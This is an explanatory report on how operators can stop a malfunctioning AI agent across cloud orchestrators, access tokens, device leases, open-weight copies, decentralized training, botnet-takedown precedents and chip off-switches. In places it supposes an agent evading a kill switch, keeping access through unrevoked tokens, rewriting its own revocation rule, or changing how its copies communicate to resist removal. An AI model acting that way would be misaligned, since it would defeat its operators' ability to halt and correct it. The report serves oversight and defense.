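Cloud operators often run programs under an orchestrator, software that assigns programs to servers and replaces copies that fail. Kubernetes is a widely used example. The operator declares a desired state, such as six running copies of the shop agent. Control loops compare that state with what is running and act to correct any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* likens them to a thermostat. If an engineer kills one copy, a loop detects that only five are running and starts another.

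Kubernetes can start the replacement before the old copy has ended, because it stops counting a copy as in service once its shutdown begins. An engineer who kills all six copies without changing the declaration could briefly have twelve.

The firm therefore has to change the declared number to zero. Kubernetes then ends the copies and does not replace them. However, many companies keep their declarations in a code repository, and a deployment tool may restore the repository's version whenever it finds a difference. In that case the six copies return a few minutes later. The firm therefore has to start with the freeze, which pauses the deployment tool, and then change the number.

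The same problem exists outside the orchestrator, so the host and the developer have to change their failover rules before they switch off any machine.

On 29 September 2026, automatic restarts disrupted Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, in a Swedish region. According to Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026), copies of a supporting program had to reach a database to pass an automatic health check. When network connections ran out, the copies failed the check and restarted, which left fewer of them to handle the load. Engineers added copies and computing power, but this did not restore the service. After more than five and a half hours, they changed the health check, which ended the restarts, and the service recovered 18 minutes later.

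### Graceful and forced termination

Once the declared number of copies is zero, Kubernetes stops each copy in two stages. It first sends the program a TERM signal, which is a request to exit. If the program is still running after a grace period, 30 seconds by default, Kubernetes sends a KILL signal, which the program cannot block.

A well-written shop agent would use the 30 seconds to complete the current sale, record it and exit. The firm can set a longer grace period in advance for tasks that might need it, such as a slow bank transfer. But a malfunctioning agent could use the same 30 seconds to place twenty more orders. The grace period also starts again in full if the software managing the server restarts during the wait. Graceful termination suits a planned suspension or a fault that is doing little harm. If the agent is attacking other systems, the firm should force it to stop and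 accept some half-finished tasks.

When an operator forces a deletion, Kubernetes removes the copy from its records immediately, without waiting for the server to confirm that the program has ended. The documentation warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely", and the operator would no longer see it in the list of running copies.

The firm therefore cannot rely on the orchestrator's list to confirm the shutdown. It should also check the host's list of active servers, the developer's log of requests and the bank's log of logins. Of these three, only the host's list would show an idle copy.

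The way Kubernetes stops programs also affects the evidence of what an agent did. Companies often run a helper program, called a sidecar, next to the main one to collect its logs. During a graceful shutdown, Kubernetes stops sidecars last so they can record the agent's final actions. If the grace period runs out first, Kubernetes stops all the remaining programs at once, and the last log entries may never leave the server.

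### Tokens that work after the account is closed

Killing the known copies does not stop an unlisted copy or an intruder who has stolen the agent's credentials. The firm relies on revoking the agent's credentials to stop either one, and revocation is often slow.

A program usually presents its main credential once and receives an access token, which it then sends with every call. Many tokens are signed statements of what the holder may do and until when. The receiving service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. This check is fast, but it does not show whether someone has closed the account. For example, Microsoft says Azure DevOps, its platform for software developers, may take up to an hour to detect that an administrator has deleted a user's account.

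Many programs also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets them obtain new access tokens. The IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, an internet standard, requires systems to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends ("SHOULD") that they support revoking access tokens. A company can follow the standard and still have no way to cancel an access token before it expires.

AWS checks permissions at every request. Its temporary credentials can last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, but they stop working once the customer removes the permissions behind them. That change may not take effect for a few minutes.

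That wait is a replication delay, the time a change needs to reach every copy of the permission records. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to design global applications to account for such delays. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an access policy change typically takes about two minutes to take effect, while a group membership change can take hours. Removing a member generally takes longer than adding one. To stop an agent quickly, the firm should deny the agent's own account access, not just remove the account from a group.

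AWS also has a button for revoking a role's active sessions, but pressing it once may not stop a program. A role is a set of permissions that programs can take on temporarily. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* explains that the button adds a rule blocking every session that began before a cutoff about 30 seconds in the future. A program that may still take on the role can start a new session a minute later and continue. To prevent this, the firm would have to block new sessions, wait for the block to reach every region, and then press the button again. The second press moves the cutoff forward, so it also blocks any session that began during the wait.

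### How late the last tool call can come

Suppose the German firm orders the shutdown at 14:00, the order takes 5 minutes to reach every region, and access tokens last 60 minutes. A region that has not yet received the order can issue a token just before 14:05. A supplier's system that checks only the signature and expiry time would accept that token until 15:05. If *D* is the delay in reaching every region and *L* is the lifetime of a token, the last call can come at

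*D* + *L* = 5 + 60 = 65 minutes

after the order. This is the limit for a copy that the firm missed or a token that someone stole, since a program that the firm has killed makes no calls. At forty orders a minute, a surviving copy could place 2,600 orders in that time. Some tokens last longer. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) gives 60 to 90 minutes for ordinary Microsoft tokens, which would extend the limit to 95 minutes.

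The firm could shorten the wait by using tokens that expire sooner. It could also have receiving services ask a central server whether each token is still valid, and save the answer for a while to reduce the load. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), the standard for such checks, warns that a service can accept a revoked token for as long as it relies on a saved answer. Services with the greatest need for security can check every time instead of saving answers, but this creates more traffic.

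To estimate the load, suppose the agent runs one session for each of the 10,000 shop devices, and each session has its own token and makes one tool call a minute.

| Arrangement | Last possible call after the order | Requests to the token server per second |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, no central check | 65 minutes | 3 |
| 15-minute tokens, no central check | 20 minutes | 11 |
| 5-minute tokens, no central check | 10 minutes | 33 |
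| 60-minute tokens, answers saved for 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 36 |
| 60-minute tokens, a check at every call | 5 minutes | 169 |

Even 169 requests a second is a modest load for a cloud service, though a service with a thousand times as many sessions would need far more capacity. The greater drawback is reduced availability. If the token server fails for 20 minutes, about a third of the sessions with 60-minute tokens lose access, because only their tokens expire during the failure. Every session loses access within five minutes with 5-minute tokens, and immediately with a check at every call, unless the receiving services accept unchecked tokens, which would defeat the purpose of checking.

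A failure of that length happened during the October 2025 outage in Virginia, when AWS's token service had errors and delays for 88 minutes before the first recovery. Credentials also expired on some machines running Redshift, an AWS database service. Redshift's automation tried to replace the machines but failed because AWS could not launch new ones, so some customers could not query their databases. AWS finished restoring those databases more than a day after the outage began.

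Microsoft tried shorter token lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. It now notifies some services, including Exchange email and Teams, when an administrator closes an account or revokes access. The notice can take up to 15 minutes to work. Because these services no longer depend on expiry, Microsoft lets their tokens last up to 28 hours, but a service that missed a notice might accept a revoked token for most of a day. Guest accounts do not get this protection, so an agent with a guest account in a supplier's system could keep its access longer.

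The firm can use different arrangements for different calls. If one call in ten involves a payment, checking only those calls adds about 17 requests a second. Calls that only read stock levels can use 60-minute tokens, because an extra hour of reading does little harm.

Tokens from other companies are harder to cancel, since the firm has to ask each company separately. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a standard request that would tell another company's server to revoke all of a user's tokens. If these companies adopted it, the firm could send the same request to all of them. Services that do not check tokens centrally would still take time to stop accepting the revoked ones.

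### Stopping one account, tool or pattern of use

The firm often doesn't need to stop everything. If it revokes only the bank credential, the agent can still answer customers. This is a good choice when the firm understands the fault and has blocked the agent's other ways to make purchases.

The firm could also block a pattern of use, such as any order above €5,000. The block would apply in every shop without affecting ordinary orders. But an agent could get around the limit by splitting a €6,000 order in two.

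Suspending one account is easier to verify. The US developer can close the German firm's account and check that no more requests come from it, while other customers keep their service. Within a company's own account, AWS can deny access to a single session, but this works well only if the customer labels sessions in advance. An agent that moves from one role to another can change its session name, so a block based on that name could miss it. A block based on the source identity, a label that stays the same for every role the agent takes on, would catch it.

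Many people can also depend on one account. On 19 May 2026, Google Cloud's automated systems suspended the account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. This caused widespread downtime for Railway's customers, according to IncidentHub (2026).

A total stop requires the least knowledge of the fault, but it also does the most damage to everyone else. For an ordinary malfunction, the firm could start with a narrow stop, then end the whole agent if, for example, it attempts another unauthorized payment within ten minutes. If the agent has already got around one control, or an intruder is using it, a narrow stop only gives the agent or intruder more time.

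### Securing the stop command

Anyone who can send a valid stop command can take down the service, so the regions have to authenticate the command by verifying who sent it.

Authentication also slows a stop and excludes people who may see the danger first. Perez discusses the opposite design, an escalator's stop button, which anyone may press because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. But in February 2026, riders at a station in Massachusetts passed a man trapped in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button. He died ten days later. The German firm should therefore decide who must act during each shift, as well as who is allowed to.

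A command to stop the shop agent could include the target, the time, a number that the firm never uses again, and a digital signature covering all three. Each region checks the signature and rejects any command whose number it has already received. Otherwise an attacker could record a valid command and resend it later, closing the shops' ordering system with an old stop command or undoing a shutdown with an old restart command. Because a mistaken restart can be more dangerous than a mistaken stop, the firm might let one person order a halt but require two to lift it.

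Services must also authenticate themselves before requesting a central token check. Richer requires this because an attacker could otherwise submit guesses until one turned out to be valid.

The agent must not be able to interfere with the stop command. An engineer needs the AWS permission PutRolePolicy to revoke a role's sessions, and anyone with that permission can also overwrite the rule that blocks the sessions. If the firm gave this permission to an agent that manages its own servers, the agent could restore its access. The firm should keep such permissions, the deployment settings and the logs in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials.

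The command to stop an agent should travel by a route the agent does not use. If staff send it through the queue that holds the agent's orders, a backlog of orders will delay it. If staff need the agent's identity service to sign in, the same failure that makes the agent malfunction can lock them out.

### When the management tools fail

On 2 February 2026 an automated security job at Microsoft wrongly blocked access to files needed to set up and manage virtual machines, which are rented shares of physical servers that behave like separate computers. Customers in several regions got errors when they tried to manage their machines. Microsoft's notice, reproduced in IsDown's *Virtual Machine service management issues* (2026), listed "start, stop" among the affected operations, so a customer trying to halt a workload that evening might have sent the right command and received an error.

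Microsoft itself needed more than three hours to find the faulty job and stop it. Its *Azure status history* reports that the repair then caused a second failure. When the files became available again, blocked tasks resumed all at once and overloaded the service that issues identity tokens in the East US region. Automatic retries added to the load, and routing software sent them to West US, where the service also failed. Engineers added servers twice, but this did not help. They had to remove all traffic and let it back in gradually, and the token service recovered about twelve hours after the trouble began.

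The October 2025 outage at AWS left running machines unharmed but made them harder to control. AWS's management software keeps a lease on each physical server and renews it every few minutes. When the renewals failed, the leases slowly lapsed, and the software could not change the state of any machine on a server until it had a new lease. A safety lease, by contrast, would stop the machine when it lapsed. Some customers could not sign in to the management console for more than an hour and a half that night, and could not open a support case for almost three hours.

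Permission changes can fail in a similar way. AWS makes them in Virginia, and each region works from a read-only copy of the records. If the Frankfurt region loses contact with Virginia, it keeps using its copy to approve requests. Programs there can obtain new temporary credentials for at least 24 hours and use long-term keys indefinitely. The 5-minute delay in the earlier calculation could then become a day or more, even if the firm gave a valid order immediately.

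The firm can prepare for this by arranging ways to stop the agent that don't use the cloud's management tools. Its staff could sign in to the server directly and kill the program, if their access doesn't depend on the failed service. The program could also check a stop setting in its own region before each payment, so that staff could halt payments without changing any permissions. This works only if the program still follows its own code. The bank can also block the firm's account, even if every cloud tool has failed. Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to halt an agent at every site where someone can do so. These outages support the proposal, because a company's only way to stop an agent can fail without warning.

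### Agent shutdown products in 2026

Several companies now sell or use tools for stopping agents. Most of these tools control access, so a buyer still needs a way to end the program itself.

Okta, a company that manages sign-in for other businesses, scheduled the release of Okta for AI Agents for 30 April 2026, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Okta unveils security blueprint for enterprise AI agents* (2026). Okta's announcement described a "kill switch" that can instantly revoke all of an agent's access tokens. Its support page describes a longer procedure, in which administrators have to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the server that issues its tokens. These steps prevent the agent from getting new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless administrators also revoke them. Automatic triggers are planned but not yet available, so Okta tells customers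 who need a fast response to set up monitoring alerts and a manual procedure.

If the German firm disabled all three components but forgot to revoke the existing tokens, the agent could keep using them until their 60-minute lifetime ended. The firm would also have to cancel any credential that a bank or supplier had issued outside Okta's system.

MuleSoft, a Salesforce company whose software connects business applications, sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The German firm could use it to halt one shop's session without closing the others. MuleSoft also promises that the halt will hold if the agent tries to evade it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports this promise but no test of it. A fair test would include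 an agent with a credential that the product does not manage.

OpenAI changed its internal procedure after the Hugging Face intrusion. An AI monitor reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so uncertainty leads to a pause rather than further delay. Axios reports that OpenAI wants to make shutdowns fully automatic for severe problems. The shop agent would place another 1,200 orders in 30 minutes, so the firm would do better to have its software suspend payments as soon as an alert arrives and let staff decide whether to restore them.

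## Halting copies on devices and on computers outside the operator's control

After the German firm stops its agent in the cloud, up to 10,000 small models may still be running on devices in the shops. The firm installed these devices and can send them commands, but a stop message reaches only those that are connected.

### Stop messages and leases

A device that misses a stop message keeps running. To prevent this, the operator can give each device a lease, which is a signed permission to run the model for a limited time. The device regularly asks for a new lease, and if none arrives before the old one expires, the model stops, whether the operator refused the renewal or the device's network connection failed.

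Suppose the lease lasts 60 minutes and each device renews it every 20 minutes. A device renews at 14:00 and then loses its connection. If the firm revokes the device's permission at 14:01, the device can still run until 15:00. A device that stays connected can stop at 14:20, when the firm refuses its next renewal, if the firm has programmed it to treat a refusal as a stop command.

The lease also limits how long the renewal server can be down. When an outage begins, each healthy device has between 40 and 60 minutes left, depending on when it last renewed. An outage of less than 40 minutes stops none of them, provided they retry often enough to notice that the server is back. After 50 minutes about half have stopped, and after 60 minutes all of them have. For a lease of length *L* renewed at intervals of *R*,

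longest run after revocation = *L*

longest outage that stops no healthy device = *L* − *R*

| Lease | Renewed every | A revoked device may run for | Healthy devices start to stop after | Renewals per second for 10,000 devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 33 |
| 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 8 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours | 3 |
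| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days | 0.1 |

Renewing more often helps a little. With a 60-minute lease renewed every 5 minutes, a device can keep working through a 55-minute outage, but it sends four times as many requests as it would if it renewed every 20 minutes. No schedule lets a device work through an outage longer than its lease, because a disconnected device can't distinguish a revocation from an outage. A device that can work for a day without contact can therefore keep working for a day after the firm revokes it.

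Short leases therefore add a way for all devices to fail at once. If the renewal server had depended on AWS's token service, which failed for 88 minutes in October 2025, every device on a 60-minute lease could have stopped. An attacker could cause the same result by flooding the renewal server with traffic.

A 60-minute lease on everything would defeat the purpose of the shops' small model, which is to keep serving customers when the connection fails. The firm can instead set different leases for different functions. Purchasing hardly needs one, because an offline device only stores its orders. If the program in Ireland checks a device's status before accepting stored orders, a revoked device can't buy anything when it reconnects. The remaining risk is that the device gives customers bad answers, and a 24-hour lease may be short enough to limit that.

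The firm should also keep the stop message. If 9,900 of the devices are connected, a message can stop most of them within seconds, and the lease eventually stops the others.

Both methods rely on the device to enforce the rule. It has to measure elapsed time in a way that isn't affected when a user sets the clock back. NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, a legal note for British businesses, adds that shutting down a local device remotely requires some form of access to it and a user who has not disabled the control. A shopkeeper could copy the small model to a laptop and run it without any lease check. Leases suit users who cooperate or don't know how to get around them.

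### Safe states for vehicles and medical equipment

When a lease lapses in a shop, a customer goes without an answer, but if one lapsed in a self-driving car on a motorway and the car switched off, people could die. Perez notes that even pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders.

A driverless car usually reaches a safe state by slowing down, leaving traffic and parking. But following a fixed procedure can cause harm. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is a reasonable response to most faults, but the car's software had assessed the collision incorrectly.

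An expired lease should therefore stop a vehicle from starting a new trip but let it finish the current one. After revocation, a taxi could then carry passengers for up to the length of the lease plus the longest trip, or 100 minutes with a 60-minute lease and 40-minute trips. If the fault makes driving dangerous, the operator needs a separate command to park the car at the next safe place.

Some medical equipment can't safely be switched off. A ventilator has to keep a patient breathing, and an insulin pump that stops for long enough can endanger its user. Several automated pumps already return to a preset rate when their dosing software loses data from the glucose sensor. An expired lease could trigger the same fallback and sound an alarm. A simpler program that needs no lease would then take over from the AI and keep the device working. This is safe only if the simpler program doesn't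 share the AI's fault and someone responds to the alarm.

### Copies that nobody can command

The small model in the shops is open-weight, so other people run it too. Its original developer can take down the download page or change the license for future users, but neither step affects copies already downloaded. The file does not check for messages, and anyone can run it on a computer with no internet connection.

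Privately licensed copies are easier to deal with, because the developer knows who has them. If a bank runs a licensed model on its own servers, the contract can require it to stop and delete the model on request. The developer could also supply software that works only with a current lease. A bank with administrator access might be able to remove the lease check, but it would risk losing its license, and a court could order it to comply because it is easy to identify and locate.

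Copies of stolen weights are especially hard to halt because the operator doesn't know who holds them and has no contract with the holder. In February 2023 Meta began sharing the weights of its first LLaMA model with approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but people continued to share the files.

Barnett and colleagues list two technical safeguards that developers would have to apply before a leak: models that run only on particular hardware, and models that nobody can retrain to have dangerous abilities. They rate both at their lowest level of readiness, so a developer releasing weights today can't rely on either.

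### Training and running models on volunteers' machines

In the cases above, each copy has one owner. Some startups now train models over the ordinary internet on computers that belong to many people. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes this decentralized training from training in which one company links its own data centers. An authority can order that company to stop, but in decentralized training no central body coordinates the contributors' computers.

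Kryś and colleagues warn that a true peer-to-peer network, in which the computers coordinate directly with one another, might train or run a model with "no obvious point of accountability or intervention". If one computer failed, the others could reorganize and continue. However, no project had reached that stage by 2025. Existing networks still had a server that merged everyone's updates, or an organization that assigned the work and monitored the machines, and an authority could act against either.

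In 2025 the best-known examples were models with about 10 billion weights, which performed worse than other models of their size. One of them, INTELLECT-1, used at most 14 groups of computers, all from approved contributors. Two projects from 2026 were much more open to contributors.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model of 72 billion weights was trained by contributors who could join and leave freely. Each contributor trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, compressed the changes and uploaded them to storage run by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company. A validator program scored the uploads and chose which ones everybody would merge. On standard tests, the finished model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023.

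Shutting down this run's validator or shared storage would still have stopped contributors from merging their work until they arranged a replacement. But each contributor would have kept a full copy of the model as it stood that day. The project has since published the finished weights, so closing the network now would not stop anyone from running them.

The other project is harder to disrupt by removing machines, but its contributors can't keep a working model for themselves. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 8.6 billion weights over 40 days on 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics cards. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. In tests on a smaller model, training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in averaging updates. It recovered once the system dropped the failing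 machines, so switching off machines at random would achieve little.

Avraham and colleagues split the model into seven consecutive stages, and each machine held only one. Every batch of data has to pass through all seven, so switching off every machine that held the fourth stage, for example, would halt the run while most of the network was still working. An authority that did this would also have to shut down the Authorizer, a single program that admits new machines and assigns them to stages that have too few. If it shut down only the Authorizer, the run would have lost about 15 machines a day with no replacements.

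The 2026 projects therefore support the warning about removing single machines, but both networks still have a point of control. They advanced more in openness than in scale. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest decentralized runs used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) of training text. That is within the range Epoch AI gave for earlier runs.

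Running a model on many separate machines takes less coordination than training it, because a machine that can hold the whole model doesn't need updates from the others. Epoch AI describes a 2025 project in which more than 800 machines generated outputs from a model with 32 billion weights. If an authority closed such a project's coordinating server, the shared task would end, but the owner of any machine with a full copy could still run the model.

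### How far scarce hardware limits these copies

Kryś and colleagues argue that releasing a model's weights doesn't by itself put it into large-scale use, which still takes specialized chips that few can afford. Covenant-72B supports this argument, since each contributor was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are expensive data-center chips. The run on consumer cards used about one eighteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

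The limit weakens as smaller models catch up with older, larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, scored within about three points of Llama 2 70B on a broad multiple-choice test, although the older model had come out only nine months earlier and had about nine times as many weights. One test does not measure everything the larger model could do, but an ability that needs a server today may fit on a gaming computer within a few years. An authority that relies on scarce hardware would then have to monitor home computers.

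Decentralized training is also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the computation used in such projects had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with five-fold for leading models. It calculated that decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued, but it doubts that volunteers will gather enough chips this decade. For comparison, it cites Folding@home, a volunteer project for medical research that at its peak had enough raw computing power to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 in about 100 days. Kryś and colleagues caution that such figures don't carry over directly to AI training, which is a very different kind of work.

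### How police and companies have disabled botnets

Botnet takedowns are the closest practical precedent for stopping unwanted programs on thousands of machines in many countries. The owners usually don't know that criminals are using their machines.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in late 2008, calculated a list of internet domains every day and checked them for instructions. In early 2009, without a court order, a coalition of Microsoft, security companies and organizations that run internet domains began calculating the lists in advance and registering or blocking the domains. The worm's makers then raised the number of possible domains from 250 a day to 50,000, and the operators of more than 100 national domains agreed to help the coalition. The coalition kept the makers from using most of the infected computers but did not remove the worm. Microsoft still detected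 it on about 1.7 million computers in late 2011.

Later operations sent commands to the infected computers. In January 2021, police in several countries took over servers of Emotet, a program that criminals used to install other malware. They had identified about 1.6 million infected computers worldwide, according to the Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. The police replaced a file that these computers would download in a routine update. The new file changed Emotet's encryption keys and directed the computers to police servers.

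The update spread slowly even though police controlled the servers. FBI agent Newman (2021) told a court in *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* that about 2,000 American computers had received the file after three and a half weeks, while more than 45,000 appeared to be infected. A computer had to be on and contact the right server to get the file. The police also scheduled Emotet to uninstall itself on 25 April 2021. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* puts the number of affected computers at roughly one million. That figure matches its estimate of the whole network, so it can't be taken as a count of confirmed removals.

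In August 2023 the FBI redirected the traffic of another botnet, Qakbot, through its own servers and instructed the infected computers to download an uninstaller. The FBI had identified more than 700,000 infected computers, including over 200,000 in the United States, according to the Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

PlugX, a spying program that the US government attributes to hackers paid by China, contained a command to delete itself. French police gained access to the server that controlled one version, and the FBI worked with them to send the command. The operation ended in January 2025 after cleaning about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. SecurityWeek notes that computers isolated from the internet would never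 receive the command, and that PlugX would survive on infected flash drives not plugged in at the time.

### A peer-to-peer botnet in 2026

The police operation most similar to shutting down decentralized AI was the takedown of the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026. Sality, first seen in 2003, was a peer-to-peer network with no central server for police to take over. Techzine's *Police take down 23-year-old Sality botnet* reports that it had infected a million devices at its peak. By 2026 the botnet had more than 15,000 devices.

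CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the security company cut off the operator of the Sality malware from the machines it had infected. Each infected machine kept a list of publicly reachable machines that passed on the operator's instructions, and checked every 40 minutes whether they were still online. Sality accepted any machine that gave the correct responses, without checking who ran it. CrowdStrike replaced the real entries on these lists with its own servers. The malware is still on the infected machines.

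This weakens the idea that a peer-to-peer network can't be stopped, but it depended on an unusually weak design. Sality did not verify its members, and its operator had no practical way to update the program. The 2026 training projects do check contributors, through the Authorizer or the validator. Those checks would make it harder for a defender to join and sabotage the work, but the Authorizer and the validator are also central points that an authority could order closed. A network whose members verify one another's work without a central program would be harder to stop. Kryś and colleagues report that some developers are working towards this.

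### Warrants, consent and machines abroad

The owners of the infected computers did not consent in advance to the Emotet, Qakbot or PlugX operations. In the United States, judges authorized the operations by warrant instead. Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorize remote searches of computers in five or more judicial districts if someone has damaged them without authorization. Without this rule, agents might need a separate warrant in every district.

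According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the ninth request in the PlugX case, each warrant lasted 14 days and let the FBI delete PlugX but not collect the content of files. The FBI had tested the deletion command to confirm that it did not affect legitimate files. It asked to delay telling the computers' owners until 11 January 2025 so that the hackers would not learn of the operation and change the malware. It then planned to notify the owners through their internet providers.

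In the Emotet case, foreign police changed the file on servers in their own countries, and infected computers elsewhere downloaded it. Newman sought an American warrant "out of an abundance of caution", in case a court regarded the FBI and the foreign police as a joint venture. In the Qakbot case, by contrast, the FBI's own servers sent the uninstaller to computers in the United States "and elsewhere". Six other countries took part, but a US warrant doesn't make a removal lawful in a country that didn't take part.

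In the more careful PlugX operation, the FBI requested each infected computer's internet address and sent the delete command only to those in the United States. Sekoia, the French security company that had found the command, built a portal where other governments could choose which of their own networks to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that the campaign sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses. This approach respects each country's authority over its own territory, but it leaves the program running wherever a government doesn't act.

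In the operation against the Sality malware, CrowdStrike worked with law enforcement to isolate infected machines worldwide. American authorities seized related domains, and police in Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against other domains in Europe, according to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. The nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation is helping internet providers find the owners of infected machines so the owners can remove the malware themselves.

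American courts also still authorize direct removal. In November 2026, the FBI and its partners removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers that spread it. The malware had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026), so cleaning the servers was a much smaller task than reaching every victim.

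### What came back

Emotet returned in November 2021, less than seven months after the scheduled uninstall, when criminals used another botnet to install a new version.

The Department of Justice's *Leader of Qakbot Malware Conspiracy Indicted for Involvement in Global Ransomware Scheme* describes the 2025 indictment of Rustam Gallyamov, a Russian man. Prosecutors allege that after losing the Qakbot botnet, his group switched to tricking companies' employees into granting access to their systems, and that it was still attacking American victims in January 2025. They have not proved the allegations in court. The authorities also seized more than $24 million in cryptocurrency from him, which may have hurt the group more than the loss of its software.

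These operations were incomplete but useful, because they interrupted harm for months or longer. They did not prevent skilled people who were still free from starting again.

### Where the comparison with AI copies fails

Police could stop Emotet, Qakbot and PlugX because the programs regularly contacted a server for instructions. The German firm's leases also rely on devices checking in. A downloaded model doesn't contact a server, so police have nothing to take over and would have to find each copy separately.

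People whose computers are infected with Emotet are usually glad to have it removed, but someone who downloaded a model wants to use it and can restore it from a backup minutes after a deletion. The owner may also have built a business on the model, so removing it can cause losses, whereas the FBI could remove PlugX without affecting anything the owner used.

The American legal basis would rarely apply either, because Rule 41(b)(6)(B) covers computers that someone has damaged without authorization. A person who lawfully downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home has not damaged a computer, even if the government later decides the model is dangerous. Authorities would need a new law to delete such copies, and other countries might not adopt it.

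Sality's protocol had barely changed in 20 years, so CrowdStrike could study it and plan the operation around its weaknesses. An AI agent that can write code might change how its copies communicate once it detected that some had disappeared. Defenders would then have less time to act and more reason to target all the copies at once.

The PlugX precedent fits best if an agent breaks into other people's computers and installs copies of itself there. The owners would be victims, and a judge could issue the same kind of warrant. If the copies all sent their requests to one hosted model, its developer could cut them off by closing the account. If each copy carried its own small model and worked alone, police would have to clean the machines one by one.

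## Building a shutdown control into the chips

Anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without permission, but they still need a processor. Researchers have therefore proposed AI chips with an operating license, a lease that the chip enforces by stopping or slowing down if nobody renews it. A shopkeeper can escape the software leases on the shop devices by copying the model, but an owner would have to alter the chip or find one without the check to escape a lease enforced in the circuits.

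Off-switches built into chips are so far a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates them as technically plausible but says no working prototype exists. No law in Perez's survey covers chips already in operation.

### How an operating license would work

Whoever issues the licenses keeps a secret key for signing them. A protected module in the chip holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't make one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives the most detailed account of a renewal:

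1. The module generates a random number.
2. The chip's owner sends the number to the issuer.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that number and returns it.
4. The module checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance.
5. The module subtracts one from the allowance for each operation it permits.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the module blocks the part of the chip it controls.

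The random number prevents an owner from using the same license twice. It is 128 bits long, and Petrie estimates a chance of about 10⁻²⁵ that it matches the number in any of 36 trillion earlier licenses.

A license could instead carry an expiry date, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner can't set back. Petrie avoids the need for a clock by having the license allow a set number of operations. But an owner can make that allowance last longer by running the chip more slowly. At a tenth of full speed, one day's allowance would last ten days.

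Petrie's design has no stop command, because nobody can reliably send one to a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. The chip therefore runs until its remaining allowance is used up. Petrie suggests licenses valid for days, so that owners can keep operating during a network failure. With a one-day license on the large model's chips, the shop agent could place 57,600 more orders before the model stopped. The chips lose their allowance when they lose power, so a cooperative data center could stop them sooner by restarting them, but it could just as easily leave them off. Operating licenses are mainly useful against owners who refuse to stop or whom nobody can find.

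### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

The module could also slow the chip. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which a chip falls to 1% of its performance when its license expires. An answer that normally takes five seconds would then take more than eight minutes. Intel has sold a similar product, On Demand, which unlocks features already present in a processor.

Ma and Forzani (2026) object in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. They simulated finer controls on Nvidia's A100, mostly by restricting its cache, the fast memory on the chip. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% while a model processed a prompt, but had almost no effect while it generated an answer. Slowing the cache's responses mainly reduced performance while the model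 generated an answer, so limiting both stages would require both controls. After a cut in cache size, performance settled within 80,000 clock cycles, less than a tenth of a millisecond.

If the large model's speed limits the shop agent, an 80% cut would reduce the agent's orders from 40 a minute to eight. The German firm's staff would have more time to investigate, but money would still be leaving the account.

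### From a security module to thousands of off-switches

*Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed putting a security module on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless the chip had up-to-date firmware (the software built into a device) and, where the law required one, a current license from the manufacturer or a regulator. The first use would be export control, since the issuer could refuse to renew a smuggled chip's license.

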